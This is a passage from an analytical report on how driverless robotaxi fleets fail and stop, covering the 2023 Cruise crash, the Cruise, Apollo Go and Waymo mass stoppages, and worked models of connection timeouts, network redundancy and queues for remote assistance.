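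The drafters amended the fallback requirements again before the June vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Its summary mentions no definition of an unsafe stopping place. The document also says that the regulation relies more on a manufacturer's safety management and safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, than on pass-or-fail tests. Whether a vehicle stops in its lane or pulls over will therefore probably depend in large part on the manufacturer's argument and how hard an approval authority questions it.

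### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A crash in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023 is evidence against a rule that always favours clearing the lane. A driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent and a legal review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the most favourable light possible.

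A human-driven Nissan in the next lane struck the woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
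| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 s | The car registers the wheel slip and begins to slow |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h, and she survived with serious injuries. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) if the wheel slip had not triggered a fault response. That response took three seconds. Exponent's report calls it an "immediate stop" but elsewhere describes it as a gradual slowing.

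Exponent blamed three errors for the second movement, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car's system misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own location. No hardware had broken, and Exponent identified no software fault in the narrow sense. The car pulled over as designed for the type of collision it had mistakenly detected. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified them as part of a person.

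Cruise's own recall conceded that the rule was wrong. It covered 950 vehicles, and the notice quoted by NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, describes software that could make a car pull out of traffic after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. (California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits by then.)

The car should have stayed where it first stopped, in the lane. This is consistent with Smith's floor, because a person under the car is part of the environment and makes it unsafe to move. But the car has to apply any such rule using its own perception, which had failed here. The definition therefore could not have kept the car in place, though an investigator can use it afterwards to conclude that the car should have stayed.

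Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it knows where every pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone beneath it, and that a brief wait for remote assistance is worth the blocked lane. The timing supports waiting. The car waited a twentieth of a second, and the assistants were connected within five seconds. One of them had seen, on slightly delayed video, a person thrown onto the bonnet. A pause of even 15 seconds would probably have given them a chance to keep the car still, though it would have helped only if the car stayed put by default when nobody answered. Koopman speculates that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have helped make the car so quick to pull over.

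The threshold used earlier for false and missed stops roughly indicates when such a wait is worthwhile. Suppose that driving off with a person under the car is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a slow city street for half a minute. The car should then wait whenever the chance that someone is under it exceeds about 0.1 percent. After an unexplained impact, the chance is nearly always higher than that. On an unlit freeway, however, waiting could cause a deadly crash. If driving off with a person under the car is only ten times as harmful as waiting there, the threshold rises to about 9 percent, and a car that has clipped a traffic barrel should probably drive to the shoulder.

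A fleet-wide order to "pull over and park" is a problem for a car that has just hit something. The control room cannot check a thousand cars for collisions before it sends the order, so each car needs a built-in exception. After any detected impact, the car stays still, whatever the order says, until somebody has looked at the scene and released it. The exception would have to cover every kind of impact, since the Cruise car detected a collision but misjudged what kind it was. On fast roads, the car would need a different rule.

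## What vehicles do when the connection is lost

A car that has lost contact with its backend cannot receive a stop order, so whether and where it stops depends entirely on its rule for lost connections.

### How a car detects a lost connection

A car that receives no messages cannot tell whether the connection has failed, for example because a server crashed, or the control room has nothing to send. Regular messages called heartbeats let it tell the difference. The car restarts a countdown each time a heartbeat arrives and treats the connection as lost if the countdown reaches zero. The length of the countdown is called the timeout.

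If the backend sends a heartbeat every half second and the timeout is two seconds, the car reacts when the fourth consecutive heartbeat fails to arrive. It therefore reacts 1.5 to 2 seconds after the connection is lost.

A heartbeat shows only that the component that sent it is working. If a gateway at the edge of the backend sends the heartbeats, cars keep receiving them even if the servers behind it crash, including the stop server, which issues stop orders. If the dispatch server sends them, cars would react to a dispatch failure even when stop orders could still reach them. The stop server should therefore send its own heartbeats.

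A link can also fail in only one direction. A car that receives heartbeats but cannot transmit looks lost to the control room and drives on as normal. The backend can let the car detect this fault by including in each heartbeat the sequence number of the last message it received from that car. If the number stops rising, the car's messages are not getting through.

The rule also has to cover what a car does when contact returns. A car that resumes by itself clears the lane soonest, but it should first check whether a stop order is still in effect. If 1,000 cars reconnect in the same second, they can overload servers that have just recovered. Engineers usually avoid this by making each device wait a random time before reconnecting.

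### Stop at once, finish the trip, or park after a while

A robotaxi drives itself, so its developers can choose how it responds to a lost connection. It can still steer and brake, and it usually has its map and destination on board. A car steered by a remote human has to stop when the link fails because it no longer has a driver.

The simplest rule is to stop the car as soon as the connection timeout expires. Industrial wireless controls use the same rule, called a passive stop. Its advantage is that nobody can keep a car running by cutting its link or jamming its radio, because either would stop the car. But any network fault that outlasts the timeout also stops the car, and a fault that affects the whole network stops many cars at once.

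The opposite rule has the car finish its trip and then park. Other road users would not notice a network fault, but the operator cannot recall the car until the trip ends. If trips last 20 minutes, a car picked at random has ten minutes left on average, so 1,000 cars with a bad update would drive a combined 167 hours before parking.

A compromise is to continue for a limited time, in the hope that the link returns, and then leave traffic and park.

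| Rule | Longest time beyond recall | Effect of a ten-second gap | Effect of a long backend failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on silence | Timeout plus braking | A stop, if the timeout is shorter than the gap | Every moving car halts within seconds of the others |
| Finish the trip | The rest of the trip | None | Cars leave traffic one by one as trips end |
| Continue briefly, then park | Timeout, extra driving time and search for a space | None | Many cars look for a kerb in the same few minutes |

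Losing contact is usually very poor evidence that somebody wants the car to stop, and stopping in response makes sense if the evidence is good. Suppose an operator sends two genuine fleet-wide stop orders a year and a car loses contact for five minutes for an unrelated reason. The chance that an order falls within those five minutes is about 1 in 53,000, or 0.002 percent, far below the threshold of about 1 percent worked out earlier for stopping a single car.

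That calculation fails if the event that calls for a stop also cuts the link, as an earthquake or an attack might, because silence is then strong evidence that a stop is needed. The car cannot tell from silence alone whether such an event or an ordinary outage has cut the link, but it can look for other signs. If its modem has a good signal and can reach other internet addresses, the fault is probably in the backend or on the way to it. If the modem finds no mast in a place where the car also lost its signal yesterday, the cause is probably a gap in coverage.

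Continuing briefly and then parking seems the best of the three rules for a working car in city traffic. The time allowed should depend on the road. On an elevated motorway with exits two kilometres apart, a car at 60 km/h needs up to two minutes to reach the next exit, so a one-minute limit would leave many cars stranded in a lane. The drawback of a two-minute limit is that a car with faulty driving software could also keep driving for that long.

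### How many false stops a timeout causes

The number of false stops under a stop-on-silence rule depends on how often connection gaps outlast the timeout. Suppose, with invented rates, that 1,000 cars are on the road and each has one gap longer than 2 seconds per 10 driving hours. A 2-second timeout then causes 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 false stops an hour across the fleet. If each car has one gap longer than 30 seconds per 1,000 driving hours, a 30-second timeout causes one false stop an hour.

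The harm also depends on how long each car stands still. The average number of cars standing at any moment is the number of stops per hour multiplied by the length of each stop in hours. At 100 stops an hour, that average is 5 cars if each resumes by itself after 3 minutes, and 75 if each has to wait 45 minutes for a crew. With the 30-second timeout, the average is less than one car even with a 45-minute wait.

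The trade-off is that a disconnected car keeps driving for 28 more seconds, which is 389 metres at 50 km/h. That is a small drawback compared with 99 avoidable stops an hour, at least while the connection gaps are random.

When the backend fails, every car loses contact at the same moment, so all 1,000 cars halt at about the same time, after 2 seconds with the shorter timeout or 30 seconds with the longer one. A longer timeout helps only if it outlasts the failure. A 30-second timeout would outlast a 20-second server restart but not a 20-minute outage.

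Annual totals don't show this difference. If the fleet drives 16 hours a day, one false stop an hour comes to 5,840 a year, and people in the city might barely notice them. A single backend failure adds only 1,000 stops to the total, but they all happen at the same time.

The control room can use the same arithmetic to recognise a common-cause failure early. If unrelated connection gaps stop one car an hour on average, the chance of ten or more stopping in a given hour is about 1 in 9 million. An operator who sees ten stop should immediately assume a common cause and order any cars still reachable to pull over to the kerb before they lose contact too.

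### Cruise's lost connections in 2022 and 2023

On 28 June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped across San Francisco over 90 minutes after they lost touch with a company server, according to internal messages described in Wired's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). It is unclear from the messages whether the cars lost contact one after another or together. If the failure spread gradually, an early warning would have been useful because the company had time to move the other cars.

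Around midnight near Golden Gate Park, a driver named Calvin Hu stopped behind two Cruise cars that did not move when the light turned green. A third stood in the next lane and more stopped behind him, so he drove over the kerbs of the median to get out. An eyewitness in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) counted as many as 20 cars at the corner of Gough and Fulton streets, where they stood for about two hours. The blockage lasted until employees arrived, according to Engadget's *A swarm of Cruise robotaxis blocked San Francisco traffic for hours*.

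Six weeks earlier, on the evening of 18 May, Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. Internal documents seen by Wired describe cars sitting in the street while staff could not locate them or speak to the riders. The same fault cut off access to the system that remote operators used to steer stopped cars to the roadside. A Cruise spokesperson gave a milder account, saying the cars "were able to move over" using their fallback systems.

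Cruise said it programmed its cars to pull over and switch on their hazard lights when they had a technical problem. On 28 June some stopped in traffic lanes and crosswalks instead, and the company's spokesperson did not answer questions about such incidents. Perhaps the cars followed a different rule when they lost contact with the server than they did for other faults, or perhaps they tried to pull over and failed, which is plausible at a junction already full of Cruise cars.

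In May, an anonymous Cruise employee warned the California Public Utilities Commission that cars regularly entered a "Vehicle Retrieval Event", alone or in clusters, in which the fallback systems failed and someone had to intervene by hand. The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems* (2022) quotes the letter. One anonymous letter is weak evidence on its own, but the internal documents support it for at least two nights. California required operators to certify that they had a two-way link to each car, and Bryant Walker Smith told Wired that losing that link might breach Cruise's permits.

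The August 2023 stoppage was smaller and apparently had a different cause. Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's board of supervisors, counted about ten Cruise cars stalled at an intersection in the city. According to text messages between Peskin and a Cruise government affairs manager, poor mobile connectivity had made it harder for the company to reroute its cars remotely. This better explains why the cars stayed there than why they stopped. They may have stopped for some ordinary reason and then waited for help that could not reach them. The evidence is also weaker than for 2022, since blaming the mobile network suits the company.

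A second mobile carrier might have helped in August 2023, when the network was the weak point, but it would not have helped on 28 June 2022, because both carriers would have connected to the same unavailable server.

### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

More cars stopped in Wuhan than in either of the 2022 Cruise incidents with a known count, and the cause is less certain. At about 8:57 pm, the city's traffic police began to receive calls about Apollo Go cars stopped in the road, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). The Los Angeles Times noted that it was the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China.

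At least 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, according to a traffic officer in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A later Chinese account, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), estimates that 80 to 100 cars stopped on the second and third ring roads and other main roads. The share of the fleet affected is uncertain because sources disagree on the fleet's size. 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) says Baidu had about 400 cars in the city, but a machine-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says it had more than 1,000. On those numbers, roughly a tenth to a quarter of the fleet stopped. The remaining cars may have been off the road at nine in the evening, or the fault may have affected only part of the fleet.

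Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) describes how some robotaxis stopped in the fast lane with traffic on both sides. Other vehicles rear-ended several of them. Police reported no injuries.

#### The passengers' accounts

A passenger named Lu gave the fullest account. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road while the app continued to show his trip as active. Customer service did not answer. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that Lu filmed his calls from the rear-seat screen and that the system repeatedly cut them off.

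After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder. Lu told Wang that it had moved only after the in-car SOS system responded. Lu still did not dare to get out and left only when police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at about 11 pm, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*.

HK01 reports that a passenger named Zhou received messages in her car throughout the ride saying that it had a problem and that she should not open the door. The car still drove for more than ten minutes before stopping on an elevated road. No company staff came, and a passing traffic officer helped her leave.

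A third passenger's car stopped after turning a corner, and a message on the screen promised staff within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, he pressed the SOS button and reached an agent in about ten seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger opened the door and walked away. Another passenger needed more than 20 calls to get through, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

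At least one SOS call connected within seconds, so the help line was working at least in part. There may have been too few agents for a hundred calls at once, or the in-car calls may have depended partly on the servers that had failed. Either way, passengers should not have to call for help through the same system whose failure made them need it.

#### A suspension of four months

The cars stopped automatically on 31 March, but the suspension that followed was ordered. Customer service first told Wang that operations had resumed, then confirmed on 1 April that Apollo Go was taking no passengers anywhere in Wuhan. Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities also froze new permits for driverless cars because of the stoppage.

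Service halted in other cities too. According to the commentator 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, it was back to normal by late June in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen but not in Nanjing or Hefei. In Wuhan, the cars stood under covers in car parks. The app still listed the city as open, but anyone who tried to book got a message that no cars were free.

Rides resumed in three Wuhan districts at the start of August, about four months after the outage. FintecDaily describes a cautious restart away from the busiest central roads. Passengers in one district got cars easily, while those in another waited a long time and got none. MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026) lists 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter, and the number had fallen to about 1 million in the second. A false stop of a few hours can thus lead to months of lost business, although the authorities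 and the company chose the wider suspension, which the fault itself did not cause.

#### What stopped the cars

The police have said only that a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system failure" and that they were still looking for the exact cause. On 2 April, an official of Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish their findings. FintecDaily mentioned this promise five months later but cited no published findings.

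The Chinese outlet 数智研究社 stated as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost communication with the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that halted them where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown with the backend was more likely than a driving software failure, because so many cars had stopped at once. Industry insiders quoted by the Shanghai outlet The Paper suggested instead that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check.

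Baidu has not confirmed what caused the outage. Its customer service agents cited a network problem that night, but this was not a technical finding. On an earnings call in May, its chief executive, Robin Li, described "system and operational complexities" that emerge only at larger scale, but did not mention the outage. In August Baidu (2026) told investors about "operational adjustments in certain domestic cities due to regulatory considerations" and a systematic review of its driving systems and procedures. The outage does not appear in the written results that Baidu (2026) published that day.

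It is unclear who gave the reason for the Wuhan suspension. 星岛头条's *百度「萝卜快跑」停驶事故后 据报中国暂停发放自动驾驶汽车牌照* (2026) reports that Baidu said service had stopped because the local government was investigating. The same outlet's article the next day attributes similar information to unnamed people, though both articles rely on the same Bloomberg report.

A lost connection to the backend is the most plausible explanation. It fits the simultaneous stops, the messages about the network and the fact that Lu's car could later drive to the shoulder, which rules out broken steering or brakes in that car. But an expired security certificate or a bad configuration file could also make a hundred cars fail a self-check while every radio link was working, and staff might well call that a network problem too.

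If the cars did lose contact, it is unclear which link-loss rule they followed. Lu's car stopped abruptly, which looks like a rule to stop as soon as contact is lost. Zhou's car drove for ten minutes while displaying a warning, which looks more like a rule that allows driving for a limited time, except that the car then stopped in the road instead of parking. The warning may also have been unrelated to the connection.

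Whatever the trigger, the cars stopped in poor places. Zhu said that they should ideally have been able to pull over to the roadside. Lu's car eventually did so, which suggests that the vehicle and the road would have allowed it from the start. If so, stopping in the lane counts as a failure of the driving system under Smith's test. A draft Chinese national standard completed in June would require cars to use their own systems to deal with lost communication.

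### Redundant carriers, satellites and servers

A car can have two modems, each using a different mobile carrier. If each carrier is unavailable 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both are unavailable 0.01 percent of the time. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, an average of 0.1 would then be out of contact at any moment, compared with 10 if each car had only one modem.

A second carrier makes a car less likely to lose its connection, but carriers often share power supplies and cables, so their failures are seldom independent. Suppose each carrier is down 1 percent of the time, and a tenth of that downtime comes from causes that disable both. Shared causes then leave cars without a link 0.1 percent of the time, and coinciding independent failures add less than 0.01 percent. The second carrier therefore reduces lost time about tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected if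 all failures were independent. Most of the remaining lost time comes from large shared outages that stop many cars together. A tunnel or an underground garage may also block both carriers.

If a car takes five seconds to connect to a second carrier after detecting that the first connection has failed, a 2-second timeout will stop it before the backup is ready. Sending heartbeats over both connections all the time avoids this, because the car then times out only when heartbeats stop arriving on both.

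A satellite link shares less infrastructure with the mobile networks, so it can keep working when a power cut has shut down every mast in a city, as long as the car and the satellite's ground station have power. Delay is not a serious obstacle, because a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back to the ground, and much less with satellites in low orbit. Stop orders and heartbeats are tiny, so a cheap, low-bandwidth satellite service could carry them.

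A low-bandwidth satellite link could deliver a command such as "pull over and park", but it might be useless for remote assistance, which needs video to show the assistant, for example, a confusing junction ahead. The car also needs a fairly clear view of the sky. Tall buildings block part of that view, and tunnels and garages block all of it, so a satellite link fills few of the coverage gaps that affect individual cars. It is mainly useful when the ground network fails across a region.

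None of these links helps if they all connect to the same failed backend. An analyst who spoke to Wang after the Wuhan outage urged operators to reconsider redundancy in the on-board systems, the backend and the communication links together. For a fleet-wide stop, the most useful step is probably to run the stop service on separate servers from dispatch, maps and customer support. The service only needs to send heartbeats, hold the current stop orders and record which cars have acknowledged them. If the booking system crashed, the heartbeats would then continue and the crash would not cause the cars to stop.

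A second copy of the stop service at another site protects against fire, flood and a local power cut. It protects much less against software mistakes, since engineers usually install the same version at both sites. An operator can reduce that risk by updating one site a day before the other. Both sites may still depend on the same certificate, and if vehicles are set to stop when they lose contact, its expiry would halt every car on the road.

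## Power failures and overloaded remote assistance

A car with a working connection can also get stuck if nobody answers its request for remote assistance. This happened repeatedly in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. According to Fortune (2025), that was nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

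The most detailed account is Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that three weeks earlier a Waymo representative had cited trade secrets in declining to give the commission a count of stalled cars or a timeline.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes wait for a remote assistant to confirm before proceeding.

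The timeline below combines the filing with text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages, and its article also appeared in Mass Transit as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The time of the public announcement comes from Mission Local (2025).

| Time | Event |
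|---|---|
| Noon | Cars meet the first dark lights and cross without notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts bringing cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests begin to far exceed their usual volume |
| 5:46 pm | Lurie texts Mawakana that a car is blocking a fire engine |
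| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends service and speeds up the parking and recall of cars |
| Shortly after 7 pm | Waymo announces the suspension |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana writes that all cars have pulled over or are heading to base |

The system coped for about five hours. The Voice of San Francisco, reporting on a city hearing in March 2026, says it stopped coping because cars were meeting a growing number of traffic lights without power by evening. Nightfall may also have contributed, since the sun set a few minutes before 5 pm and an unlit junction is harder to interpret in the dark.

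The overload spread to Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City staff, who could have told Waymo which junctions its cars were blocking, called the line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

### What the count of 1,593 stops means

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area, counting a car that got stuck at four junctions four times. Only 829 cars entered the area, and Waymo had about 1,000 in the whole city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Local News Matters and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, were therefore wrong to report that more than 1,500 vehicles were left inoperable or stalled. The average was nearly two stops per car that entered the area, but Waymo has not disclosed how many different cars stopped.

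More than 96 percent of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, which is consistent with SFCTA's figure of at least 63 retrievals (just under 4 percent). Some of those cars were already parked out of the way when someone came for them.

Waymo argues that the total exaggerates its cars' effect on traffic because it includes waits at congested merges, behind other stationary vehicles and near erratic drivers. It adds that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. This is a fair objection, but the count also leaves out every pause shorter than 120 seconds. A car that waits 100 seconds at each of five junctions holds up traffic five times and adds nothing to the total. Waymo could have settled much of this by giving the number of stoppage events on an ordinary Saturday, but the filing does not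 include that figure.

The length of the stops matters as much as their number. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, for a total of at least 53 hours. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic.

### Lost mobile coverage and depots without power

Axios reported that the blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote assistants. Smith speculated the same, but added that the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. In its filing, Waymo blamed the volume of requests and did not mention lost coverage.

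A complete loss of contact is unlikely, because Waymo received a surge of requests and its later order to park or return evidently reached many cars. Patchy coverage is quite possible. Many mobile masts have backup batteries that last a few hours, so some that lost power early in the afternoon could have failed at about the time the trouble started. A weak signal would also have slowed each answer, because an assistant needs to see the junction. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish these effects from a staff shortage.

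The power loss at Waymo's own sites appears only in a footnote to the filing, which does not identify the sites or explain why the outage there was a reason to bring cars back. Perhaps the chargers had no power and Waymo wanted the cars back while they could still make the trip. The Chronicle describes a video of cars stopped with their indicators flashing outside the depot at 14th and Folsom streets, in which the narrator speaks of "absolute mayhem".

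A depot without electricity still has parking spaces, but it cannot charge cars, and its gates and local network may not work. The blackout was thus a common-cause failure, because the same fire that made it necessary to take cars off the street also impaired the place they were supposed to go.

### How a queue for help can halt a fleet

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the trouble can start suddenly after hours of normal driving. In the model, *N* cars are on the road, each makes *r* requests per hour of driving, and the remote staff answer *S* requests an hour. A car waiting for an answer does not drive, so it makes no new requests.

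If the staff can keep up with requests, almost no car waits. If they cannot, stopped cars accumulate until the cars still driving make only as many requests as the staff can answer. In a fleet of *N* cars, where each driving car makes requests at rate *r* and the staff can answer them at rate *S*, the number driving settles at *S*/*r* and the number stopped at *N* − *S*/*r*. The average wait is the number stopped divided by *S*.

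Take 800 cars and 30 assistants who each answer one request a minute, so that *S* is 1,800.

| Requests per driving hour (*r*) | Cars driving | Cars standing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0 | Almost none |
| 2 | 800 | 0 | Short |
| 3 | 600 | 200 | 6 min 40 s |
| 6 | 300 | 500 | 16 min 40 s |

The limit is *S*/*N*, or 2.25 requests per car per hour. Below that limit, a manager in the control room would see busy staff and moving cars. If requests rise from two to three per car per hour, a quarter of the fleet is left stationary.

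Once the fleet is past the limit, adding cars does not increase the number driving. With 1,200 cars and the same staff at *r* = 3, still only 600 are driving, and the number standing rises by 400. An operator that expands its fleet without adding staff or reducing requests therefore moves closer to the limit, unnoticed, on ordinary days.

The example is more severe than what happened in San Francisco. At *r* = 3, it produces about 1,800 long waits in one hour, more than Waymo's cars had in eleven hours. The real overload was probably shorter or affected fewer cars at once.

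#### Why cars that block other cars make it worse

The model assumes that a car drives off as soon as its request is answered. In a line of five robotaxis at a junction, only the first can do that. If the assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear the fourth car while the first is still waiting, and the fourth may have to send another request once the road opens.

Suppose a quarter of the answers go to cars that cannot move. The staff's useful answers fall from 1,800 to 1,350 an hour, and at *r* = 3 the number of standing cars rises from 200 to 350. The additional standing cars block more of the others, so an even larger share of the answers is wasted.

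Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that Saturday. He said clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. He also thought poor sorting of requests could cause worse delays than the staff shortage alone. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) that the other cars in a long line "turn into paperweights" when the first one cannot determine how to proceed.

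An operator could reduce this problem by first answering the request from the car at the front of each line. It knows where all its cars are, so it can work out their order, at least where no other vehicles stand between them.

### The recall in waves

At about 5:55 pm Waymo ordered a fleet-wide stop, in addition to the cars' automatic stops. This is one of the few fleet-wide commands with a public record. Waymo stopped taking new passengers, told the cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots "in waves", according to its blog post. Cars with passengers finished their trips first. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the hearing that this was the company's protocol.

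The model suggests that parking first was sensible because a car driving to the depot still has to cross dark junctions and may request help at each one, while a parked car sends no requests. In the example with 200 cars standing and 600 driving, parking 300 of the driving cars halves the flow of new requests to 900 an hour. The staff could then clear the queue in about 22 minutes. After that, the operator can release parked cars in groups small enough for the staff to handle, which also avoids a line of cars outside the depot gate.

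It is unclear who prompted the order. Lurie said he called Mawakana and asked her to get the cars off the road immediately, and that Waymo complied. His first text came nine minutes before the suspension, but the Chronicle does not report when he called. In its filing, Waymo attributed the decision to street conditions. Its staff told the hearing that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had proved too optimistic, which suggests that Waymo had been waiting for power to return.

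Two and a half hours after the recall began, some cars were still on their way, and Mawakana told the mayor that congestion sometimes made pulling over the better choice. Tow truck operators told Axios that they had been towing Waymo cars for hours before service resumed on Sunday afternoon. Neither Waymo's post nor its filing gives the number of cars in each wave or the time when the last car left the street.

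### Waymo's fixes

Waymo told the commission in January that it had made two changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces their requests for help. Frances Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

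In the model, the alert allows an earlier response, and marking the region lowers *r*. If *r* jumps from 1 to 3, about 79 cars are stopped after ten minutes and about 187 after 55 minutes, which is roughly how long Waymo took to suspend service after the surge began. Marking the region at ten minutes brings *r* back to 1 and clears the queue in about five more minutes, while marking it at 55 minutes clears the queue in about ten. Cars blocking one another would make the later case much worse than calculated, so the alert is worth having.

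Reducing requests is also cheaper than hiring. To keep up with 800 cars at *r* = 6, the operator would need 80 assistants instead of 30, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. The extra staff would, however, help with unforeseen surges. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to expand its staff and have many more people available in emergencies. Waymo's assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and the company would not tell the supervisors when it would add capacity.

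The drawback of the marking is that humans check fewer crossings. Waymo says it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the jams would not have occurred without them. Whether the checks can be safely removed depends on how often an assistant told a car to wait when it would otherwise have driven into danger. Waymo's public accounts do not include that figure. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If one unchecked crossing in 10,000 were dangerous, removing every check would add less than one dangerous crossing to a blackout of that size. If one in 100 were dangerous, it would add up to 70.

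Both fixes also need a working network and staff to apply them. If the cell masts fail before staff have marked the region, the cars don't receive the update and keep sending requests that reach nobody. A car that has passed four dark traffic signals in a row could reasonably infer a blackout on its own.

### The Fourth of July 2026

*Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that some drivers got stuck behind Waymo cars for over three hours on the way home. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of the company's cars became stranded in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show. Waymo blamed extreme congestion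 and said "several" vehicles were affected.

The traffic lights were working that July evening, so there was no blackout to mark and nothing to trigger an alert for requests about dead lights. The evening is therefore little evidence of how well the two fixes work in a blackout, but it shows that they are narrow, because cars could stop in large numbers in a dense crowd like July's as well as at dark lights like December's.

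Remote assistance may have failed as well, though the evidence is thin. Many people in the area told ABC7 that they had lost phone service. Koopman told the station that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that even with a good signal, a few dozen assistants could not free 100 stuck cars at once. He was speaking generally, and Waymo has not confirmed either problem. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, and many of the cars may have had nowhere to go.

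In *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, Trock (2026) reports that some cars then ran out of charge in the middle of the road, and that Waymo employees and the fire department needed several hours to reach and clear them. An electric car stuck in a jam uses little energy for driving, but its computers, sensors and air conditioning keep running. If they draw 2.5 kilowatts, a car with 5 kilowatt-hours left will run out in two hours.

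A car with an empty battery cannot carry out a remote order to move. More remote staff or a better network would not help, and a tow truck has to get through the traffic jam that the car is part of. A simple rule can prevent this. A car should leave traffic when its charge falls below a set reserve, and an operator should not send cars with half-empty batteries into a crowd that will take three hours to disperse. Waymo also knew the date and place of the fireworks, so it could have kept most of its cars out of the Presidio that evening.

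### Pausing before the trouble starts

Waymo acted earlier in the storms of November 2026. On the morning of the 18th it reduced the number of cars on the road in advance, then suspended service in the Bay Area at about 11 am, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). At least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets, by the mayor's count. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and staff tried for half an hour before they managed to guide it remotely to the right-hand lane.

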